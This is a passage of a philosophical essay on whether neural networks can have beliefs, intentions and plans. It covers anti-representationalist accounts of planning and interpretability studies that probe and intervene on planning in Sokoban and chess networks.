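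Another proposal treats the human brain as a connectionist system that can sort things into categories, acquire goal-directed dispositions, work out what to do, and reflect on its own states. On this view, the system becomes a self when it uses reflection to construct narratives that make sense of its actions, and keeps its actions consistent with those narratives. If this is correct, connectionism is compatible with rational agency. But the system is an agent because of its reflection and narrative rather than its distributed coding, so a network without these abilities would be no closer to agency for having the same kind of architecture as a brain.

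*Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) presents a neural model with built-in states that play the roles of beliefs and intentions. The model controls a simulated vehicle with an arm and a camera, which can collect paint from tall buckets and apply it to small cubes. The resulting colour depends on the paint and the cube's previous colour, according to arbitrary rules that the model learns by trial and error. Its designers also give the model a desire for a cube of a certain colour.

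In this model, a mental state is a level of activity that keeps itself going. A simplified unit, or node, illustrates the idea. Its activity u moves towards the value

h + s + c·g(u),

where h is a negative resting level, s is the input, c is the strength with which the node excites itself, and g(u) is 1 if u is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Let h be −2 and c be 3. With no input, the node rests at −2. An input of 1 raises it only to −1, so it stays off. An input of 2.5 takes it above 0, so it begins to excite itself and settles at −2 + 2.5 + 3 = 3.5. If the input then drops back to 1, the node settles at −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 and stays on, although the same input was too weak to turn it on. Even with no input at all it stays on, at 1. It turns off if another node inhibits it with an input of −2, because −2 − 2 + 3 = −1.

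Tekülve and Schöner's model pairs each intention with a second node that represents its condition of satisfaction, the outcome that would fulfil it. When perception matches the predicted outcome, the second node activates and switches the intention off. Other nodes block later steps until earlier ones have succeeded. In one simulation, the desired colour activated a belief about which paint to put on which cube. The vehicle fetched the paint but had no memory of a suitable cube. A node that signals failure then ended the attempt to remember, and the vehicle started exploring. It found an object of the right colour, rejected it because it was a bucket, and kept exploring until it found a cube to paint.

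The intentions in this model resist disturbance, control the steps towards an outcome, and end when the outcome is achieved. These are several of the roles that the planning theory gives to intentions. The beliefs satisfy propositional modularity because each has its own node. Tekülve and Schöner show that neural activity can implement separate beliefs and intentions, but not that a network with distributed storage would develop them, since the designers laid out the architecture and the model learned mainly the rules about colours. They describe the model's treatment of prior intentions as "somewhat rudimentary" and its goals as "entirely trivial and static".

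### What an activation pattern must do to count as a belief

Nobody assigns a node to each belief in a language model, so researchers need criteria for recognising one. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four in 2024, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

- **Accuracy.** The state should track the truth.
- **Coherence.** The states should fit together logically. A model should not represent both a statement and its negation as true.
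- **Uniformity.** One method of reading the state should work across subjects, for geography as well as for chemistry.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in producing its outputs.

These criteria can apply to a distributed pattern because none of them requires a belief to have its own unit or weight. A model could therefore meet them even if premise (2) of the eliminativist argument were true and its states were not fully separate. The criteria are better understood as conditions for having measured a system's beliefs at all than as a definition of belief, since people hold many false and inconsistent beliefs. If a state were accurate or coherent no more often than chance, there would be no reason to call it a belief.

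Current methods do not meet this standard. The probes that did worse than chance on negated statements in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments fail the test of coherence. They may have been detecting simple, positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia. A better probe might still find a state that tracks truth. According to Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, attempts to measure a model's confidence have similar trouble. A model's report of its own confidence depends partly on chance in how it generates text. Asking the same question many times gives results that vary with the settings the user chooses. The probability that the model assigns to the next word is not the same as confidence in a proposition, because different words can state the same proposition.

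Use is easier to test than coherence because researchers can intervene on activations. Millière and Buckner also describe how to look for a mistaken state. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe classifies its internal state as "plural". If researchers change only that state to "singular" and the verb becomes singular, the model's mistake probably came from misrepresenting the subject. The same procedure could in principle trace a false answer about the world to a false internal state.

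Interventions do not easily settle the question that Ramsey and colleagues raised about Alice. In another of their examples, Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either fact is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. Suppose that a language model draws this conclusion from a text containing both facts, and still draws it after researchers erase the information about the hotel from its activations. The model may never have used that information, or it may have used it originally and relied on the fact about the train only after the erasure. To find out, the researchers would have to trace the original computation and look for an intermediate step, such as a state that represents the butler as not having been at the hotel.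 This would be hard, but the question makes sense for the language model, whereas Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense for Network A.

Simon Goldstein and Levinstein concluded in 2024 that there are strong reasons to think language models have internal representations, but that it is debatable whether these amount to beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to produce action in a stable way, and a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. People's answers to surveys also depend on wording, so not every such change is evidence against belief. But if a model denied something it had just asserted whenever the prompt changed slightly, it would be hard to say which claim it believed.

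David Chalmers suggested a way round this in 2025. His programme of "propositional interpretability" looks for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that relate a system to propositions as beliefs and desires do but may lack some features of the human versions. Researchers could then report that a model has a state that represents a proposition as true and guides its answers, without deciding whether that state is a belief in the full sense. This is useful for describing machines, but finding such a state and calling it a generalized propositional attitude would leave open whether the model believes anything in the sense in which Henry does.

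Intentions would need different criteria, because a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas an intention is supposed to make the world fit it. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit, and Tekülve and Schöner organise their model around it. Accuracy is the wrong test for an intention, since someone who intends to fly to Lisbon has made no mistake merely because she is still at home. Using a probe to read from a coding agent's activations which file it will edit next would not be enough to establish an intention, since the state might be a prediction or just an early stage in computing the output. Researchers would also have to show that the state does what intentions do, such as excluding conflicting steps. Coherence would still apply, but it would require that the agent be able to carry out all its intentions together.

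## Whether there can be plans without representations

Anyone who searches a network's activations for an intention assumes that an agent with a plan has an inner state that represents what it will do. From the late 1980s, several researchers in robotics, cognitive science and anthropology questioned this assumption. If people can plan without such a state, a network that lacks one may be able to plan too.

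### Robots, a steam engine and a canoe

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised robots that built an inner model of their surroundings, worked out a plan from the model and only then moved. His own robots had layers of simple control circuits that linked sensors to motors. In one of them, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Another robot, Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. When Herbert detected a can, it drove up to it and stopped. The arm began to reach because the wheels had stopped turning, not because another part of the program had signalled that there was a can to pick up. The hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. No part of Herbert represented the sequence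 of steps, though someone watching might have thought it had a plan for fetching the can.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder took his example from the steam engine. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he described the governor that James Watt used to keep an engine running at a steady speed. A computer could do this job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. Watt's governor has a spindle, turned by the engine, with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the valve, which slows the engine down again. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, then

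θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction. (θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, and θ″ the rate at which θ′ changes.) At a steady speed, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms 0.2 metres long, g/l is 49. If the spindle turns at 8 radians per second, cos θ is 49/64 and the arms settle at about 40°. At 10 radians per second, cos θ is 49/100 and they settle at about 61°.

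Van Gelder thought it too crude to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the spindle, because the two continuously affect each other and match only when both are steady. Just after the spindle has gone from 8 to 10 radians per second, for example, the arms are still near 40°. William Bechtel replied that the angle does stand in for the speed, since the valve responds to the speed only through the arms. On either view, the governor only has to respond to the engine it is attached to.

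Philip Agre and David Chapman applied similar ideas to plans themselves in *What Are Plans For?* (1990). They had written a program, Pengi, to play a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. The game changed too quickly for a long sequence of moves to be worth calculating, so Pengi chose each move based on what was happening at the time. It kept track of things by their relation to the penguin, such as the bee that was chasing the penguin. Agre and Chapman compared plans to the directions one person gives another, and rejected the view that a plan is like a computer program that can be executed mechanically. "Turn left at the church" is only useful to someone who can recognise a church, walk round roadworks and realise when she has gone too far. Ryle's stupid chess player lacked this kind of ability, and further instruction would not have given it to him.

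The anthropologist Lucy Suchman similarly concluded in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources for action and do not determine its course. She had filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and was designed on the assumption that the user was following it. But it could detect little more than which buttons people pressed and which covers they opened, so when they misunderstood an instruction it often went on as if nothing were wrong. Suchman also described a canoeist who studies a stretch of rapids and plans a route, but has to rely on her skill in handling the canoe once she is in the water.

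Suchman did not deny that people have plans. The canoeist's plan may be one cause of her entering the rapids from the left bank, even though it does not fix any of her paddle strokes. Bratman's planning theory also treats plans as incomplete. Suchman's argument therefore counts against the view that plans work like programs, but leaves open what sort of state the canoeist is in after studying the rapids and before entering the water.

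### Tasks that seem to need representations

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied to Brooks and other anti-representationalists in 1994. They accepted that some robots manage without representations, but objected that these robots perform only tasks for which the surroundings supply suitable signals. Herbert's can is in front of it, and the governor's engine is always running. Clark and Toribio called a task representation-hungry if it concerns something absent or abstract. A thing is absent if it sends the agent no signal it could use, like tomorrow's breakfast or a friend's house in another town. Abstract things send signals, but these have no physical mark in common. The Pope's belongings, for example, include a ring, robes and a staff, and nothing in how they look shows that they are his.

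Clark and Toribio's example of a representation-hungry task comes from macaques. High-ranking females often decide fights by supporting the monkeys that groom them, so other macaques avoid fighting those groomers, even long after the grooming has stopped. Clark and Toribio thought that a good explanation would, at first sight, have to include some inner record of past grooming and of each monkey's rank. Facchin stresses that they were arguing that anti-representationalists had generalized from the easy cases, not trying to prove that representations are necessary. He also points out that a hungry task need not involve detached reflection. Someone looking for coffee beans in a supermarket is busy with what is in front of her, but her behaviour is aimed at tomorrow morning's coffee.

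Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin answered in 2014 that people can imagine absent things by re-enacting and recombining past perceptions. If perceiving something does not require representing it, they argued, re-enacting the perception does not either.

### Schlosser on the April holiday

Schlosser doubts this answer but accepts it for the sake of argument. Even if people can think about absent and abstract things without representations, he argues, that would not explain planning. Suppose a man decides in January to go on holiday some time in April, to some place with beautiful beaches. When he deliberates in January, he is thinking about something absent. But planning also includes choosing a place and a date later on, buying a ticket and eventually leaving for the airport. The argument runs as follows:

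1. A planner forms an intention at one time, and develops it and carries it out later, in circumstances that may have changed.
2. Some lasting state of the planner must therefore connect the decision with the later planning and action, and its content must be able to start out vague and become more specific.
3. A mental representation of what is to be done could be such a state.
4. None of the resources that anti-representationalists currently have could provide one.
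5. So representations are the only plausible explanation of planning.

Premise (4) matters most, and Schlosser defends it by going through five resources. He does not claim to have shown that any other explanation is impossible.

**Affordances** are opportunities for action that a creature can perceive directly, such as a chance to sit on a chair. They help explain how people respond intelligently to a situation without first thinking about it. But the man's decision in January guides him through months in which he perceives no opportunity to go to a beach.

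Re-enactment might explain how he imagines the beach and perhaps even how he deliberates. But it could explain how he carries out his decision only if he went through the deliberation again at every step, which people plainly do not do.

Dispositions and habits do last, but this may be the man's first holiday. Getting up, calling a taxi and boarding a plane may each be a habit of his, but the combination is new. An anti-representationalist could say instead that to make a decision is to acquire a disposition. Schlosser admits that this is plausible for simple intentions, such as the intention to invite a friend to dinner on seeing her at work. The holiday is different because, when the man decides to take it, there is not yet any particular type of action for him to be disposed to perform.

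**Internalised social abilities** are skills that people first practise openly and with others. Children count on their fingers before they do sums in their heads, and perhaps they learn to plan in a similar way. Schlosser objects that learning language and taking part in social practices seem to require shared plans. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues have argued that they do, although some enactivists deny this. Schlosser's main objection is that an internalised ability must be some state of the person. If that state is a representation, the anti-representationalist account fails, and if it is a disposition, the account again faces the problem of the vague plan.

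**Dynamical systems theory** describes how a system changes over time, as van Gelder's equation does for the governor. It uses attractors, which are states or regions that a system moves towards once it is near them, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Perhaps an intention is an attractor that forms in January and changes as the plan develops. Schlosser argues that this attractor cannot be a property of the man together with his surroundings, because these change constantly between January and April, while the intention has to persist. So it must be an internal state of the man, either a disposition or a representation. To explain how he develops his plan, there would also have to be attractors for the vague goal and for each of its parts, such as the flight and the hotel. Schlosser thinks that these attractors would be representations in a strong sense.

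The self-exciting nodes that serve as intentions in Tekülve and Schöner's model are attractors, since they stay on after the input that turned them on has gone. Dynamical theory describes these internal states well, and they also represent something to be done. Finding an attractor that functions as an intention therefore does not avoid representations.

Schlosser's treatment of dispositions is easier to resist. The man's decision does seem to change what he is disposed to do, even before he has chosen a place. He will now look twice at an advertisement for cheap flights, turn down a job that starts in April, and renew a passport that expires in March. An anti-representationalist could say that his intention is just this cluster of dispositions. But the actions have little in common except their connection to the holiday, and if he cancels it, he will lose all the dispositions at once. A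 single state that represents the holiday would explain this. An anti-representationalist needs another explanation, so the example supports Schlosser's conclusion in the modest form he gives it.

He also uses planning against modest anti-representationalists. They are committed to three claims, he argues, that cannot all be true:

- Explaining skilled coping does not require representations.
- Intentions and long-term plans often start, guide or constrain skilled coping.
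- Intentions and long-term plans are representations.

Hubert Dreyfus tried to avoid the conflict by saying that plans merely trigger skilled activity. Schlosser answers that plans also guide the activity while it is going on, and that even a trigger is part of the explanation. But a modest anti-representationalist could limit the first claim to the movements that make up skilled coping, and accept that the coping as a whole involves representations. A woman's plan to catch a plane explains why she is driving to the airport and why she is in a hurry, but explaining how she keeps the car in its lane may require no further representation.

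### Planning as skilled coordination

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) sketch an account of planning without representations in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*. Schlosser, writing in the same year, says such an account is missing, though their paper was not a reply to his. Kiverstein and Rietveld hold that thinking about absent things developed gradually out of simpler ways of dealing with the surroundings. Even a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar is dealing with something it has not yet reached. An expert ice climber prepares for the whole route, not only her next move. On their account, planning is the same kind of skill on a longer timescale.

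Kiverstein and Rietveld give the example of a man who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. He can tell the time from his watch, leave through his office door and reach the station by his usual route. These affordances fit together because other people have organised clocks, timetables and trains, and he has learned to take part in these practices. The train is absent for most of the afternoon, but he is always responding to something present. Kiverstein and Rietveld conclude that he never has to reason about an inner substitute for the train.

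This explains how he gets to the station, but not why he is going there. Suppose that two women share an office and have the same skills, the same habits and a view of the same clock. In the morning, one agreed to be home for dinner and the other decided to stay in town for a concert. At five o'clock, only the first gets up to leave. Kiverstein and Rietveld could say that the two women are ready for different actions. But if they have been in these different states since the morning, through meetings and lunch, then each has a lasting state that connects her decision with a later action. Schlosser was asking about this kind of state, and calling it readiness does not show that it represents nothing.

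Kiverstein and Rietveld's account of imagination raises the same difficulty. They discuss the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro's description of imagining his childhood home, including a Jimi Hendrix poster on the bedroom wall. They suggest that he is pretending to do what he would do if he saw the poster, and that this requires no inner model. But they also allow that his re-enactment may not resemble his past experience. If it can be inaccurate in this way, and he relies on it to describe the room, it nearly meets their own definition of a representation, which is the usual one of a stand-in that can be wrong.

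### Intentions as a practice with words

Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Distal engagement*, also reject representations, but they think Kiverstein and Rietveld have left out intentions for the future. The watch and the timetable matter to the commuter only because he already intends to have dinner at home. Intentions also affect what people notice. A pen can be used for writing, marking a page or stirring coffee, and someone who wants a bookmark will attend to its shape and length. After deciding to save for a house, a woman may find an invitation to a new restaurant less attractive, although her skills and the restaurant have not changed.

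Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin explain such intentions by language. Children learn to regulate what they do together by talking, and later learn to direct the same kind of talk at themselves. Someone enjoying lunch with a friend may remind herself that she has an appointment, and end the lunch. Someone who wants to drive across town for a burrito may remind herself that she has errands to run. People use words to choose between courses of action when they form an intention, and to keep to their choice when they carry it out. They therefore see an intention as part of the activity of regulating oneself over time, and deny that it is an inner thing that directs this activity. In their view, people speak of an intention as a thing because of how they have learned to talk.

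They anticipate the objection that words are themselves representations, and reply that even if a sentence represents something, the process of producing it need not involve representations. This is correct, since a printing press also produces sentences. They add that an intention can succeed or fail without being true or false, except insofar as people treat it as true or false when talking about it. But the same is true of desire-like representations, such as a shopping list, which isn't false just because nobody has bought the items yet.

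What happens between the reminders is harder to explain. The woman at lunch did not think about her appointment all morning, and then she reminded herself of it at about the right time. Even if her words explain why she left, something still has to explain why they came to her then and why they were about that appointment. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin would probably mention her skill in regulating herself, but a general skill of reminding oneself does not contain the information that today's appointment is at two. Either some state of hers preserved that information, or something outside her did, such as a diary. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin call self-directed speech "incorporated" rather than internalised, because they see it as something a person does in the world even when nobody can hear it. This wording does not answer Schlosser's question about what lasts.

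Planning may also be older than language. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin themselves mention some evidence that non-human primates and birds in the crow family make long-term plans. If so, talking to oneself may be how people plan so far ahead and in such detail, but planning is possible without it.

Segundo-Ortin and Kalis (2022), in *Intentions in Ecological Psychology*, draw on Anscombe to explain what intentions are if they are not representational states. Anscombe asks whether the question "Why?" applies to what someone is doing, and this might tell us what it is for the man to intend to go on holiday. He can say that he is looking at flights because he is going away in April. But Schlosser asks how a decision the man made in January enables him to give this answer in March. Someone could accept Anscombe's account of intention and still explain this ability by representations.

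### Facchin on information in the environment

Facchin argues that the challenge from hungry tasks rests on the false assumption that when a thing is absent or abstract, the surroundings generally do not supply the information needed to deal with it. He does not try to explain planning without representations. In his example, Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She cannot see it from there and has no mental map of the city, but she gets all the information she needs from signs, metro maps, her phone and passers-by, and soon arrives.

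Facchin gives many similar cases. Bartenders line up different glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Some wasps leave a chemical mark on places they have already searched. A network with no hidden units, trained on sonar echoes, learned to tell mines from rocks, although no single feature of the echo distinguishes them. Facchin argues that this network had no inner representations to add to the signal, since in such networks these would be patterns of activity in hidden units. The researchers who trained it found that networks with hidden units did better. Facchin also notes that representationalists usually hold that the eye receives ambiguous signals and that feedback from a moving body reaches the brain too late to control the movement. If so, he argues, seeing and moving are already representation-hungry tasks, and Clark and Toribio themselves admit that some robots perform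 them without representations.

These arguments may weaken Clark and Toribio's challenge, but they do not affect Schlosser's, because he already grants that people can deal with absent and abstract things without representations. Milan's signs show Benedetta the way to both the cathedral and the football stadium, but not which of the two she has decided to visit. Facchin considers a related objection, about why she follows the signs to the metro and not those to the toilets. He replies that this asks him to explain what goes on inside her, which he does not need to do because he is not defending anti-representationalism. That is a fair defence of his own claim, but anyone who wants to show that there can be plans without representations does need to give such an explanation.

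The closest Schlosser comes to a plan without representations is with robots that have no memory but use their position relative to the walls to solve a maze in which an early signal shows which way to turn later. After a signal on the left, for example, a robot might move to the left wall, follow it down the corridor and turn left at the end. Its position connects the signal with the turn, so nothing inside the robot needs to connect them. But if someone pushes it over to the right wall halfway down, it will turn right. The holidaymaker's decision has to survive much greater disturbances, so Schlosser thinks the relation between an agent and its surroundings is too unstable to be an intention.

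### What follows for learned networks

If Schlosser is right, premise (1) of the argument against machine agency is true of planning, as far as representations are concerned. Nobody can then defend the view that a network plans by saying that people plan without representations too. A radical anti-representationalist who accepted his argument would have to conclude that no human or machine plans. Someone who accepts that human plans involve representations can ask whether a network has them as well. The answer would depend on premise (2), and therefore on whether training has produced a state that lasts beyond the occasion on which it formed, can start out vague, and guides both further planning and action. Schlosser's argument does not require this state to be a sentence or a symbol, so a distributed pattern of activity could qualify.

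The language-based account seems more favourable to language models. They learned from text in which people make plans, remind themselves of them and give them up. A coding agent may write that it must fix a failing test before updating the documentation, and then do the two tasks in that order. If intending is a practice of regulating oneself with words, such an agent appears to have at least part of the practice. One could test whether the words regulate the agent's behaviour by changing the reminder and seeing whether the agent changes the order of its work.

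Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin do not discuss AI, but they would probably reject this conclusion. They take their account of language from enactivists who regard speaking as one of three connected aspects of a living body's activity. The other two are keeping itself alive and dealing with its surroundings by moving and perceiving. On this view, people talk to themselves to manage tensions in lives they are already leading. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin also warn against confusing the skill of using language with what that skill produces, and a language model learns from what it produces.

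Kiverstein and Rietveld hold that living systems have purposes because they have to keep themselves going, whereas computational systems, like thermostats, get their goals from their design. They say this is why computational systems have to rely on representations. On their view, finding representations in a network would not show that it is any closer to having plans of its own. A learned network fits their description imperfectly, since nobody programs its representations, but training does not make it keep itself alive.

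Their refusal does not follow from what they say about planning. Neither the example of the 17.30 train nor the account of self-directed speech explains why only a living thing could coordinate its actions or regulate itself with words. That restriction comes from a separate theory about purposes. A philosopher who accepted the language-based account of intentions but rejected that theory would have a reason to take some language-model agents seriously as planners. She would also face the problem of the appointment, but if an agent's earlier words stay in its input, it is at least clear where the information is between reminders.

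## What has been found of planning inside trained networks

If Schlosser is right, a network plans only if training has given it representations of what it is going to do. Researchers have looked for such representations in networks that solve Sokoban puzzles, play chess and write rhymes. As in the experiments on grammatical number, they usually read information off the activations first, then change the activations to test whether the network uses that information.

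### Sokoban from the outside

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 board. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost a small fraction of a point with every step. It had no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching ahead. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, and it did almost as well with seven boxes. On harder levels, its success rate rose by about 5% when the researchers made it wait several steps before its first move, even though the board stayed the same.

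Guez and colleagues counted these results as evidence of planning because they judged planning by what a system achieves, regardless of what goes on inside it. The benefit of waiting suggests that the network was working something out, but does not show what. A large stock of learned reactions might account for much of the rest of the results.

### Reading a route and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design, which they had trained on 250 million moves. It has three layers (groups of units that process the input in turn) and runs through all three three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues suspected that the activations on a square might represent the direction in which the player would next push a box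 off it.

To find out, they let the network play 3,000 games and recorded its activations. They then used what happened later in each game to label every square "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never" (if the network didn't push a box off it again). They trained a probe on these examples. For each label, the probe has 32 weights, one for each activation on the square. It scores a label by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, then picks the label with the highest score.

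Suppose a square had only two activations, (2, 1), and the probe's weights were (1, −1) for "right", (−1, 2) for "down" and (−1, −1) for "never". The scores would be 2 − 1 = 1 for "right", −2 + 2 = 0 for "down" and −2 − 1 = −3 for "never", so the probe would predict a push to the right.

Doing this for every square produces a map of arrows. In the trained network, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. The probe is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself, because it is very simple and receives the activations of only one square. Bush and colleagues also trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse.

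The arrows also changed before the player moved. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first path to appear was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves better and better.

This shows only that the information is there. To test whether the network uses it, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations. In the example, adding the weights for "down" turns (2, 1) into (1, 3). The scores are now 1 − 3 = −2 for "right", −1 + 6 = 5 for "down" and −1 − 3 = −4 for "never". The probe will therefore predict "down", but the player may still push the box to the right, as it would if nothing else in the network depended on these two activations.

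Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. In the last layer, this worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% with random weights of similar size. In other levels, where the player had a short and a long route to walk, the intervention worked in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% with random weights. The intervention was less effective in the first layer, where it redirected boxes in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random weights.

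These results are hard to explain if the network merely reacts to the board, because the board was the same with and without the intervention. They also suggest that the activations work together as a plan, because the researchers marked only the first step of the long route and the network supplied the rest.

### When readable information is not used

That experiment used simple levels that the researchers had made themselves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar network on difficult standard levels and tried several probes. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which is 100% only if the probe finds every case and reports no false ones. It also shows how often changing the activations changed the behaviour as intended. Some changes would have made the level unsolvable, so the last column counts a trial as a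 success if any of the possible alternatives worked.

| What the probe predicted | F1 score | Behaviour changed accordingly | At least one alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in which boxes will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Directions in which the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will be filled next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

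The probe for boxes predicted more than 90% of their moves 50 steps in advance, and the network clearly used much of the information the probe read. The next box was slightly easier to predict than the player's path, but changing the information about the next box rarely affected what the network did. Someone who had only trained probes would have concluded that the network used several kinds of plan, when it mainly used one.

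Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. Most of these circles occur in the first five steps of a level, when a careless push can do the most harm. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The plan that the probe read also improved faster during circles than at comparable times without them. So the circles seem to give the network time to complete its plan before it does something irreversible.

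In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network represented several plans at once or assigned each of them a value. They tentatively concluded that it does not search, in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. Their later work partly revises this conclusion.

### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's weights and found that they could read its plan without a probe. The three layers have 96 activations for each square, 59 of which concern routes. One, for example, is high on a square if a box that reaches it will be pushed to the right.

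The plan grows because the connections between neighbouring squares pass this activity along. A high "right" activation on one square raises the "right" activation on the next. Other connections let a path turn a corner when it can't continue straight on. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so that another route can replace them. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, their activations inhibit each other and the stronger one persists.

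The researchers demonstrated this competition in a level with two equally good routes for a box. At first both routes were active, but one was slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. So the network can represent competing routes and select one, which is closer to search than the earlier paper suggested. But it does not seem to calculate each route's reward. It usually selects a shorter route because that route links the box to the target sooner.

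Taufeeque and colleagues point out that these connections contain part of a model of the game, since they reflect where a box ends up when it is pushed in a given direction. Butlin was willing to ascribe action for reasons to systems that search forward with a model, but the examples were systems designed to have one. Here, training provided no model but still produced something with part of the same function.

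Another experiment tested whether the network keeps its plan or works it out again at every step. The researchers erased what the 59 route activations had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from its latest view of the board. Its success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 activations lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route activations, to match that number, lowered it by 41.3%. The network therefore relies on a plan that it carries forward, unlike the corridor program that erased its calculation after each move.

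The network can even store a step for later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one set of activations holds the second box's direction until the first box has passed, and then another set takes it over. This lasting state connects something the network has worked out with a later action, although the delay is measured in game moves, not months.

When Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a worse plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually returned to a better one. This is weak evidence against commitment, in the sense of sticking to a plan when a better one turns up, because they changed the activations only on the square where the box or the player was. The activations elsewhere probably still favoured the original plan. A fairer test would let the network settle on one of two equal routes by itself and then remove a wall to make the other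 route slightly shorter. If the network kept to its choice until the difference was large, there would be some reason to think it commits to plans as well as searching for them.

### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with an ordinary search procedure. They examined the network alone, with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers, about 109 million weights, and separate activations for each square of the board. It had learned from positions in which an earlier version had used search to find good moves.

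The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because those were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White gives up a knight. A player looking only one move ahead would see just the loss, but Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on another square.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find where the network stores the information it needs to choose a move. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on both positions and copied one square's activations from the run on the changed position into the run on the original. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, that square's original activations must have held information important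 to the choice.

The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the third move would end, such as the rook's square in the example. Changing that square in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the squares not directly involved, changing the one with the largest effect was equivalent, on average, to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

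Jenner and colleagues claimed only that the network looks ahead along one line of play in some difficult positions. They did not test whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since found evidence that it considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the current position.

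Even so, looking ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but chose another at the last layer. Patching showed that the network was looking ahead in these puzzles much as it did in those it solved. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually played something quieter. In 97% of the cases, its estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it played.

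Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. When they adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than restore rejected solutions. Whether or not they are right about the cause, a network can work out a winning line without playing it, so finding such a line in its activations does not show that it has settled on playing it.

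The chess network also shows that a network can look ahead without being an agent. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Leela's network is close to such a case, and Jenner's results suggest that it has learned some of the planner's method as well as its answers. But it would not be an agent under Butlin's account, because it learned from recorded choices and not from the consequences of its own moves. The Sokoban network, which did learn from consequences, would qualify. The version of the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied also keeps nothing from one move to the next, so it could carry out a plan over several moves only by finding it again each time.

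### Choosing a rhyme in advance

When a language model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it might choose words one at a time and find a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose the rhyme first and write the line to fit.

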